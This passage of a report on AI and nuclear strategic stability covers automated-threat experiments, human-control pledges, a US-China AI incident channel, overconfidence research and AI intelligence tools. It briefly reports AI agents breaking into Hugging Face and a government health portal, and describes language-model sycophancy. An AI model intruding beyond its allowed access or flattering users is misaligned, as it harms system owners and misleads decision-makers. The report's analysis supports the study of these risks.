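Automation increased these effects. Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% without it. In the paper's analysis, perceived credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of this difference in opposition.

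Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, and increased support for significantly higher defence spending and for keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly worsen any of these reactions compared with a threat under human control, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would. They suggest that opinion of Russia was already so poor after any explicit threat that it had little room to get worse.

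In all three studies, explicit threats worked better than the vague warning. Each study also found some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the authors call this evidence somewhat inconsistent, and it is weaker across the three studies than in the first alone. The second wording was a harder test because it left open whether a human could override the machine. If people suspect that Putin can still cancel the launch, they have less reason to treat the automated threat differently.

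The public and the MPs also disagreed about whether an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear launch. The public thought it was, but the MPs did not. Fear of an accident may keep a leader from building such a system, but it may also make a target quicker to give way, which would be a reason to build one.

The most important limit is that participants knew for certain that the system existed and was on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about this could weaken the threat, and leave the question for later research. In a real crisis, the doubt would be considerable. Intelligence agencies might learn that a leader had given such an order, but they would struggle to confirm what the software would do, and the leader would have a strong reason to keep a secret way to stop it.

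Everyone also read the vague warning before the explicit threat, so some of the change in their responses could come from seeing a second, harsher version of the story. The paper cites research suggesting that designs like this rarely distort results much. The comparison between automated and human-controlled threats in the first two studies avoids the problem because different people read each version. But all three studies concern a single sender whom the British public already distrusted, and none put an MP under the pressure of a real decision. The results show how people expect to respond to such a threat, but they do not show that a government facing one would give way.

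Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, still think the danger deserves attention. They note that the Soviet Union built Perimeter for defence, whereas a future state might automate its weapons to shield an invasion. The two uses would look different from outside. A state can automate retaliation in secret if it mainly wants to reassure its own commanders, but it has to advertise an automated threat, which works only if the target knows about it.

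### What the human-control statement covers

The main public promise against automation of this kind is the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control. As far as the speakers on a Lawfare podcast knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from it. American law also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

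In Fearon's terms, the statement ties leaders' hands only loosely. They gave up nothing to make it, and a leader who broke it would face consequences only if someone found out and cared. Its terms are also vague. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a human in the loop, who has to approve an action, from a human on the loop, who can stop an automated action but need not approve it. A government with the second arrangement could still claim that a human was in control. The association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also reports little clarity about what individual states mean by human control.

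An outsider could verify very little about how a government uses AI in nuclear command. Foreign analysts can read American law and whatever China publishes. They might notice a government closing command posts, removing crews or holding exercises in which orders travel faster than people could pass them on. But they can't inspect the software between the sensors and the launch officers. Even if a government let them, engineers could install a new version the next day.

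The promise also leaves out most of the uses of AI that worry specialists, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep the promise and still let AI sort the warnings, estimate the size of an attack and draft the options that the leader sees. The Lawfare speakers similarly said that the agreement does not fully address the real concern.

Russia is not a party to the Biden–Xi statement, though it may have more reason than the United States to automate nuclear command. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses an argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared again that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward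 Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but don't mention AI or human control.

Even so, the 2024 statement has some value. A government that wanted to threaten its rivals with an automated arsenal would have to announce it, and so publicly break its promise. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends a formal commitment by all the major nuclear powers, ideally a binding one. It also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be as hard for a rival to check as the promise, but designing one together would at least force the two sides to say what they mean by control.

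### Restraint by the state that is ahead

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which China comes to believe that the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to let it impose its will on everyone else indefinitely. Strategists call such power a decisive strategic advantage. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a government that feared for its country's survival might start a preventive war anyway. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use this advantage to destroy or subjugate its rivals.

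Sunk costs can reveal resolve, but they are a poor way for a leading state to show that it is peaceful. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful leading state. It is worth 100 to an aggressive one, which gains the same 20 plus another 80 because it can then dominate its rivals. The peaceful state would spend up to 20 to be believed, but the aggressive state would be willing to match any such amount, so spending can't tell them apart. An enforceable penalty of more than 80 for breaking a promise not to dominate rivals would work better, because even an aggressive state would then prefer to keep its word.

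But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states might no longer be able to punish the United States at all. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. A rival might believe the current president but still worry about the next one, or about how great power would change the current one.

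They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment, a penalty that would not depend on voters or allies being angry. It could also try to make itself unable to attack, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help. This would be extremely difficult to verify, because a rival would need to know that the systems it had heard of would really refuse and that no undisclosed system existed. Existing methods for making AI refuse requests are unreliable, and someone with access to a model's internal parameters can often undo them cheaply.

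In the paper's more hopeful argument, the rival does not need to be certain of American goodwill. In an invented example, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 30% chance of being destroyed or subjugated. It estimates an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get one, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is about 51%, so the rival attacks. If escrow, diplomacy and legal limits together cut the last estimate to 40%, the combined chance falls to about 26% and the rival waits. Several weak measures might therefore be enough. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the commitment has to last only until then.

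All this is theory, and no government has tried it. It also depends on the rival interpreting the measures roughly as intended. The experiments on Iran suggest that the rival's most suspicious officials would be the hardest to persuade, and those officials are likely to matter most in a government considering preventive war.

### Rules for incidents, and the US-China channel

Governments have more experience with confidence-building measures, which are agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings between rivals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests several for AI, including regular dialogue and agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972,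 in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks.

An agreement like this avoids some of the difficulty with the human-control statement because it governs behaviour that others can see. A foreign captain can see whether an uncrewed vessel stayed 500 metres away and displayed the agreed signals, even without knowing what software it runs. The agreement could also state who must answer when someone asks whether an approach was deliberate. Such rules work less well in cyberspace, where the victim may not know which country an intruder came from.

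The United States and China began to build something similar for AI in 2026. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

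VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

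A phone call alone would do little to convince Beijing that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that a government would call with probability 0.95 after an accident and 0.8 after an attack, in the second case to gain time. The call would raise the chance of an accident only from 50% to 54%. If the caller also shut the agents down and handed over their logs within the hour, and a caller was four times as likely to do this after an accident as after an attack, the chance would rise to about 83%. These numbers are again invented, but the channel should probably carry technical evidence as well as assurances. Each government would then need to get that evidence from its own companies quickly.

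Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for this to work, each government would first need to require companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he said. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the Straits Times, also asked who would be at each end of the line.

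Around 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and this claim needs confirmation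 from one of the governments.

In the same week, the United States also introduced new restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the coming tests of the relationship. American officials may regard chip controls and the incident channel as separate matters, but a Chinese official who already distrusts Washington could reasonably take the controls as the credible signal of American intentions and dismiss the channel as empty talk.

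## Testing how confident to be

A Chinese official who takes American chip controls as proof of hostility may be right and still be too sure. Analysts can also be too sure about a rival's capabilities. Two analysts may agree that a rival's software can probably find mobile launchers, while one puts the chance at 60% and the other at 95%. The second has little reason to ask for more intelligence or to plan for being wrong. Psychologists call people well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance turn out to be true. Few people manage this without practice, and the usual error is overconfidence.

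### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" can mean three different errors. The generals in the earlier example, who expected their software to find 90% of launchers when it would find 40%, overrated their own performance. A government that thinks its military AI is better than its rival's, when it is worse, overrates itself compared with others. An analyst who is 95% sure of claims that prove true 60% of the time is too certain, whatever the claims are about.

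People who make one of these errors do not always make the others. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes experiments in which people overestimated their performance on hard tasks but thought they were worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimated their performance but thought they were better than others. Making AI work against a determined enemy is hard, so if the finding carries over, a government could expect too much of its own systems while believing that its rival is ahead. It would then have a motive to strike early and too much confidence that the strike would succeed.

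An analyst can be too sure that a rival's AI is strong or too sure that it is weak. An official who learns that she is overconfident should hold her view less firmly, but she doesn't yet know whether to rate the AI higher or lower.

McDermott, a political psychologist at Brown University, attributes part of the problem to people finding it easier to think of reasons why they are right than reasons why they might be wrong. People also seldom get quick feedback. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they do it every day and soon learn whether it fell, though they still struggle with hurricanes and tornadoes. Leaders get no such practice at nuclear crises, and armed forces have little experience of AI in war.

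Using a technology can also make people think they understand it better than they do. In an interview on Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*, McDermott mentions Steve Sloman's research on people who think they know how a toilet flushes until someone asks them to explain it. Similarly, an official who uses a chatbot every day may feel he understands a rival's military AI. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with a little experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it.

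### Plans and stories

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take, and often what they will cost. McDermott recalls that when anyone asked the psychologist Amos Tversky how long a paper would take him, he always said three weeks. People make this mistake because they think about the steps ahead of them and forget how long similar work took before. In one experiment she cites, people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

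A defence ministry is likely to be too optimistic about when its own tracking network will be ready. A foreign analyst may estimate the date more accurately by looking at how late the ministry's earlier projects were, but an analyst who relies on the ministry's published schedule will be too optimistic as well.

McDermott's main military example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which she says Vladimir Putin expected to finish in three days. The Royal United Services Institute read Russian plans as allowing ten days, and the war lasted years. The forecast was badly wrong, but the case doesn't isolate the planning fallacy as the cause. Russian leaders also misjudged Ukraine's willingness to fight, and that mistake would have produced a short timetable however carefully they planned.

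People also overrate their ability to predict an outcome when the facts they have are consistent with one another, an error called the illusion of validity. Job interviewers, for example, stay confident in their impressions of candidates even when they know the research showing that such impressions are unreliable.

McDermott reports a study by the psychologist Scott Plous in which people thought that a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than nuclear war in general. That can't be right, because the first is one kind of the second. If the chance of a nuclear war starting that way is 2% and the chance of one starting any other way is 1%, the total is 3%. The specific war seemed more likely because people could picture how it would start. In the interview, McDermott illustrated the effect with estimates of 10% for nuclear use in general and 40%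 for use by a desperate Putin in Ukraine, but those figures are not survey results.

Officials could easily make this mistake about AI. Suppose a briefing describes how a rival's software locates a country's submarines, the rival's leader learns that the advantage will last six months, and he attacks during a crisis over Taiwan. Each detail makes the story more convincing but also less probable, because one more thing has to happen. The story may still be useful if it alerts officials to a danger they had overlooked. In that case, they should raise their estimate of the probability of an attack by any route, and keep it above their estimate for this particular story.

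Plous also found that a single number could change people's estimates. His chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes surveys he gave to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. Some first said whether they thought the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, while others answered the same question about 90% or 99%. Those who had seen the low number then gave lower estimates of their own, and those who had seen a high number gave higher ones, than people who had seen no number. How much they knew or cared about nuclear issues made no significant difference.

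He warns that after estimating the largest arsenal an adversary might have, people find it hard to make an accurate military assessment. The American forecasts of 500 Soviet bombers, and then 500 missiles, followed much the same pattern. He suggests also considering an equally extreme low number. A briefing that opens with the most launchers a rival's AI could find should also give the fewest it could find.

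### Scoring ten claims

An analyst can measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an analyst makes ten claims about a rival's AI, gives each a 90% chance, and later learns that six were true. Each true claim adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, and the Brier score is the average, 0.33. Lower scores are better, so although most of the claims were true, the analyst would have done better by giving each one a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25.

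| Probabilities given to the same ten claims | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0.33 |
| 50% to all ten | 0.25 |
| 60% to all ten | 0.24 |
| 80% to five, of which four were true, and 40% to five, of which two were true | 0.20 |

Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but it is barely better than saying 50%, because it doesn't separate the claims that are likely to be true from the rest. The analyst in the last row did separate them, and a leader needs advisers who can do so without being too certain.

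Ten claims are a small sample, but only six true claims would still be hard to blame on luck. If each claim really had a 90% chance and they were independent, six or fewer would prove true only about 1.3% of the time. Bad luck could reasonably explain seven true claims, since seven or fewer would prove true about 7% of the time. The calculation changes if the claims share an assumption, because one mistake could then explain all four errors.

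### What officials got wrong

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), the largest public study of its kind, analysed 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. More than 90% of most classes took part, which avoids the usual worry that officials who answer surveys differ from those who don't.

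Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The officials did have some relevant knowledge, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

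Friedman also found that the officials tended to believe whichever statement he showed them. He asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two opposite questions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

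A government that asks only whether a rival built its tracking software for a first strike may therefore overestimate the probability that it did. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that focusing on the nuclear explanation may have made the error worse. He recommends weighing several explanations at once. For tracking software, an analyst could divide 100% among a first strike, early warning, missile defence and some mixture of these, and would then have to lower one figure to raise another.

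Some officials answered in words, using terms recommended for American intelligence reports. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments of fact, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

The study measured quick judgments in a survey, but officials spend more effort on real decisions. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis and that leaders often don't have time for more analysis. The choice of statements could also have affected the results, since a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. He found similar results for nearly every group of questions, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

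Research on working analysts is less consistent. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation and found that the early ones were overconfident but that the judgments improved over the years. Careful review may have made the Canadian forecasts more cautious, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Still, a finished intelligence report may not be as overconfident as its author's first guess.

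Friedman also tested very short training. At the start of the survey, randomly selected officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the other officials, and 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities.

This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still scored worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Greater caution also doesn't help an official tell true claims from false ones. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next crisis.

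### Whether confident people attack more

In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and several colleagues, including McDermott, published a test of whether overconfidence affects decisions to fight. Participants in networked wargames played political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, were overconfident about their chance of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

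The players may have attacked because they were trying to win a game. To get closer to policy, Dominic Johnson, McDermott and colleagues gave three imaginary crises to 130 men, mostly students, at a Californian university in *Dead Certain* (2012). Each man decided as American president how to respond to a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. He could choose a concession, negotiation or military force each time, and then rated his choice's likelihood of success from 0 to 10. Men who were more confident in their choices had chosen more aggressive responses, as had men with more conservative politics.

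This second study measured confidence but could not measure overconfidence, because nobody knows what would have worked in an imaginary crisis. It also doesn't show whether confidence led the men to choose force, or whether they chose force for other reasons and then persuaded themselves that it would work. Researchers could test whether confidence in AI leads people to use force by telling randomly chosen players that their tracking software had done very well in trials, telling the others that the results were mixed, and seeing which group attacked more.

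McDermott expects something similar between governments. If both sides think their technology is superior, each expects to win, and at least one is wrong. If each government puts its chance of victory at 70%, the two estimates add up to 140%. Friedman suggests that this mutual optimism and the exaggeration of foreign threats may partly have the same cause, people's tendency to believe whatever claim they are considering. If so, the same officials could be too sure both that a rival is dangerous and that they can beat it.

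### Groups and advisers

Governments usually make such decisions in groups, but the experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues found groups as biased as individuals. Whether one member was in charge or all were equal made no significant difference. Diverse groups were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard University's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the research challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea". Kertzer said in the same piece that group discussion would probably not make Putin less willing to take greater military risks after early setbacks.

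The experiments tested hawkish biases, not calibration, so they can't show whether groups reduce excessive certainty. Friedman describes other research on groups as mixed. Members with different views can expose each other to new information, but like-minded members may end up with more extreme opinions than they started with.

Averaging advisers' estimates can help even without discussion. Suppose three advisers put the chance that a rival's system works at 90%, 60% and 30%. If the system doesn't work, their squared errors average 0.42, while the squared error of their average estimate, 60%, is 0.36. If it does work, the figures are 0.22 and 0.16. The average estimate's squared error is never larger than the advisers' average squared error, and the gap grows as they disagree more. The chair should collect written estimates before anyone speaks, since people who have heard the leader's view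 may move towards it. Averaging doesn't help if all three advisers say 90% for the same bad reason.

The choice of advisers also affects the outcome. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented research on 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 officials were, and argued that advisers' leanings on the use of force influence what the state does. A leader who appoints only hawks, or only people who agree with him, has therefore shaped the advice he will get before a crisis begins.

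### Rulers who prefer loyalty to competence

A personalist ruler holds power personally, and few institutions can restrain him. McDermott argues that such rulers are the most prone to overconfidence. Many of them rose by taking bold risks, so they trust their instincts. They choose advisers for loyalty over competence, and those advisers may fear for their jobs or their lives if they bring bad news. Unlike democratic leaders, personalist rulers don't have to persuade a wider coalition, so they have less reason to prepare a careful case.

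She thinks the problem is worse for new technology, because few people understand it. Those who do may have no place in the government, or the ruler may ignore them. An engineer who knows that a tracking system fails in bad weather might never get to tell the people who make the decisions.

Parts of this argument have support. Experiments have shown the underlying biases in many groups of people, and McDermott cites Stephen Rosen's work on tyrants and Jessica Weeks's on authoritarian regimes and the start of international conflicts. Putin's invasion of Ukraine fits McDermott's description. But she doesn't compare how accurately personalist rulers and other leaders judge AI, or give a case of such a ruler misjudging a rival's AI. The claim that personalist rulers would misjudge it more often is a reasonable conjecture.

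Other evidence makes it harder to say how much the type of regime matters. The officials Friedman surveyed were badly overconfident even though they had no ruler to please. He says it is impossible to know whether his results apply to states such as China that send no officials to these colleges. He also notes that senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. The United States had many institutions that could have demanded such an assessment.

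Historians could test part of McDermott's argument by comparing promised and actual delivery dates for weapons under different kinds of government. The promises might be propaganda, so this would be an imperfect measure of what rulers believed. In the meantime, analysts who want to know how much a personalist ruler trusts his military AI should look at who reports to him about it.

### When confidence helps

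McDermott accepts that confidence can be useful. Leaders who seem sure of winning may persuade undecided states to join them, and the larger alliance may make the enemy back down without a fight. She cites Ukraine's search for support against Russia as an example of how much allies matter. Leaders who believe their own bluff may also bluff better, because they show fewer signs of doubt.

Some researchers argue that overconfidence can itself be an advantage. *Dead Certain* cites a mathematical model in which overconfident competitors could do better than accurate ones under a wide range of conditions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* reports advantages of overconfidence in a computer simulation of war. These models help explain why the trait is so common, but they are a poor guide to nuclear decisions. Someone who competes many times can recover from some defeats if the victories bring in enough,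 but a state that loses a nuclear war may not get another chance. Dominic Johnson and his co-authors themselves think that overconfidence is likely to be misplaced today, when leaders command mass armies and modern weapons from far away.

Most of the benefits of confidence with allies and enemies come from showing it, so a leader can sound certain in public and still demand honest probabilities in private. This is difficult for someone who has to believe a message to deliver it well, but a government can have speechwriters project confidence while analysts record their doubts.

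Too little confidence can also be dangerous. Friedman notes that underconfident leaders may miss good opportunities, and a leader who underrates his own deterrent may feel pressed to act before he loses it. Friedman advises officials to give something that seems likely a probability closer to 60% than 90%. That is sensible for a quick opinion but bad advice for a claim with a long record behind it. If a navy's submarines had escaped detection in 95 of 100 realistic exercises, an adviser who cut the figure to 60% out of modesty could frighten the president needlessly. The adviser should instead ask whether the rival's new software makes those exercises out of date.

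### Remedies and the time they need

Researchers have tested some ways of improving judgment much more thoroughly than others. The times in the table for base rates, written reasons and devil's advocates are rough estimates.

| Remedy | What supports it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing officials how overconfident others have been | A randomised experiment with officials | Two minutes |
| A training course | A randomised test with volunteer forecasters and a study of intelligence analysts | About an hour, or six videos |
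| Starting from base rates | Probability theory, and research on what happens when people ignore them | Minutes to use, but days or weeks to compile |
| Writing down reasons for being wrong | Advice drawn from research on forecasting | Minutes |
| A devil's advocate | Mainly experience, some of it discouraging | Part of a meeting |
| Scored forecasts | The record of weather forecasters, and forecasting research | Months or years for forecasts, much less for factual questions |

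A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose armed forces have put 2 of 10 comparable detection technologies into reliable service within five years, so an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a rival will do so with its AI. The analyst then sees an exercise that would be three times more likely if the system were on course than if it were not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a 43% chance. An analyst who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would estimate 75%. Deciding which technologies are comparable is hard, because sonar, spy satellites and earlier software could each give a different starting figure. An analyst can try several and report the range.

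Writing down why one might be wrong is quick, and McDermott says it often makes people notice aspects of a situation they had missed, including the opponent's point of view. It works best if the reasons can be checked. A colleague who reads "the launchers in the test may have been parked in the open" can work out which photographs to examine, whereas "the rival may be deceiving us" is too vague to check.

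McDermott warns that a group may win over or exclude a devil's advocate, the person appointed to argue against its preferred view. In 1980 President Carter grew frustrated with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, so he held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. Vance's opposition was sincere rather than assigned, but an appointed critic would have even less protection than a secretary of state. A rule that the critic must be present, or must submit a written objection that the leader reads, would make the critic harder to avoid.

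McDermott also recommends that officials make a decision checklist before a crisis and practise with it. She credits hospital checklists with saving more than 100,000 lives a year, though a government can't refine its list over repeated nuclear crises the way hospitals can by counting deaths. The strongest reason to prepare is that most of these remedies take time, and an attack warning may leave almost none. A president with ten minutes can read a page of base rates and objections only if the staff have already written it.

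Scored forecasts address the lack of feedback most directly. Analysts record probabilities, learn what happened and see how well calibrated they were. But forecasts about a rival can take years to settle, and some claims about secret software may never be settled. Because officials showed similar biases on facts and forecasts, Friedman suggests using factual questions, which researchers can score immediately. Running a survey, scoring it and giving each official individual results took him about 20 minutes per class.

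Armed forces could add questions about their own AI. Before each trial, analysts would estimate how many targets the software will find, how often it will mistake a lorry for a launcher and how much decoys will reduce its success. They would learn the answers within days. An analyst who is often wrong when 90% sure about their own side's software should probably not be 90% sure about a rival's. Good scores would not prove that an analyst can judge a rival's system, because everyone knows less about it.

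## Using AI tools to assess the rival

Analysts who doubt their own estimates may turn to software for a second opinion. Armed forces and intelligence services use AI to sort images and reports. Some are trying out language models, the programs behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence or suggest how a crisis might unfold. The CIA has experimented with a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders. Such tools could correct or worsen a government's misreading of a rival.

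### What the tools could add

A warning centre receives more satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages than its staff can study. Software can compare today's activity at a missile base with years of earlier activity and pick out what is unusual. The KGB, for example, could have used it to learn how many of its 292 warning signs look odd in an ordinary week. Analysts reportedly used such tools in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan to check activity at Pakistani bases, which reduced the risk that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

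The tools can also check claims quickly. If an adviser says the rival has never moved its launchers in winter, a program can search the records before the meeting ends. The tools can suggest explanations that people keep to themselves, too. A junior analyst may hesitate to tell a hawkish minister that the rival is frightened, but she can hand him a program's list of possible motives that includes fear.

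AI tools are more useful for assessing a rival's capabilities than its intentions. Engineers can train a program on thousands of pictures of launchers and count its mistakes. Nobody has thousands of examples of a nuclear power deciding whether to attack, so a program's estimate of a rival's intentions is based on much less evidence, even if it is given to the same number of decimal places.

### Trust that depends on the answer

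People who rely on a machine may accept its output without looking for errors, which is called automation bias. Studies in aviation, medicine and the armed forces have found users accepting false alarms, missing problems that the machine did not flag and failing to check its advice against other sources. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound. It is more common among people with almost no experience of AI, while Horowitz and Kahn found that those with a little experience tend towards overconfidence. A leader and the officers who brief him could therefore make opposite errors about the same tool.

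Distrust of a machine's output is sometimes right, as it was when a Soviet officer dismissed a false missile alert in 1983, but careful checking takes time. In a Taiwan crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations.

A leader may also trust a tool only when its answer matches what he already believes. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and he consults a program that is right 80% of the time (both figures are invented). He should raise his estimate to 86% if the program reports preparations and cut it to 27% if it reports none. But if he dismisses a report of no preparations as an error, he stays at 60%, so his estimate can rise but never fall. Over many such cases his estimate would average 74%, while that of a leader who accepted either answer would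 average 60%. He would end up more alarmed than the evidence warrants, even though the program itself is unbiased. A leader who began by thinking the rival harmless, and dismissed reports of preparations, would become too relaxed.

Some language models make this worse by telling users what they want to hear, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a worried official asks a model whether an attack is coming, and the model confirms the danger 95% of the time when it is real and 85% of the time when it is not. If he already thought an attack was 60% likely, the model's agreement should raise his estimate only to 63%. He will probably give it more weight than that, because the answer is fluent and may cite real documents. He could have a colleague ask the same model the opposite question and see whether it agrees with her too. Asking a second model helps less than it seems to if its developers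 trained it on much the same texts.

### The European Leadership Network workshop

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop on how these errors might enter a nuclear crisis, held by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. They worked in groups with a "digital twin", here a simple simulation of a crisis and of the information that reaches decision-makers.

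Each group went through the same crisis three times. In the first round, it relied on diplomatic options, intelligence updates and its own discussion. In the second round, the organisers added fabricated recordings, other AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions. These remained in the third round, but the group also received warnings at points where a bias might affect its decisions, without being told what to choose.

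The groups also used an AI tool that gave forecasts and probabilities, often as graphs. When its output matched what a group expected, participants tended to take it as support for their view. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. They were more likely to set aside output that contradicted their view than to explore it. Participants also thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely on the tool regardless of its output. Few groups described a user stopping to ask what the model assumed or how anyone would detect an error in it.

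This is weak evidence for selective trust, because it comes from participants' reflections, including their guesses about how real leaders would behave. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how often groups accepted advice that supported or contradicted their views, or how many people took part. The organisers had also invited everyone to look for bias, which made participants more likely to report it.

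The effect of the built-in warnings is even less certain. The groups discussed afterwards whether the warnings had helped, but Pogrebna and Paul report no measured change in any decision. Every group also saw the warnings on its third attempt at the same crisis, so any improvement could have come from practice. A better test would assign the warnings at random. It would also give some groups advice that agreed with their first estimate, give others equally accurate advice that disagreed, and record how much each group changed its estimate.

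The workshop identified a danger that does not depend on anyone's trust in a particular tool. AI can enter a decision at several stages, from detecting an event to interpreting it and drafting options, and errors at each stage carry over to the next. Suppose an image program mistakes a convoy of lorries for missile launchers. A second program uses that result to raise the threat level, and a third drafts options for responding. The leader then sees three reports that agree because they all rest on the same misread photograph.

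### Too many plausible futures

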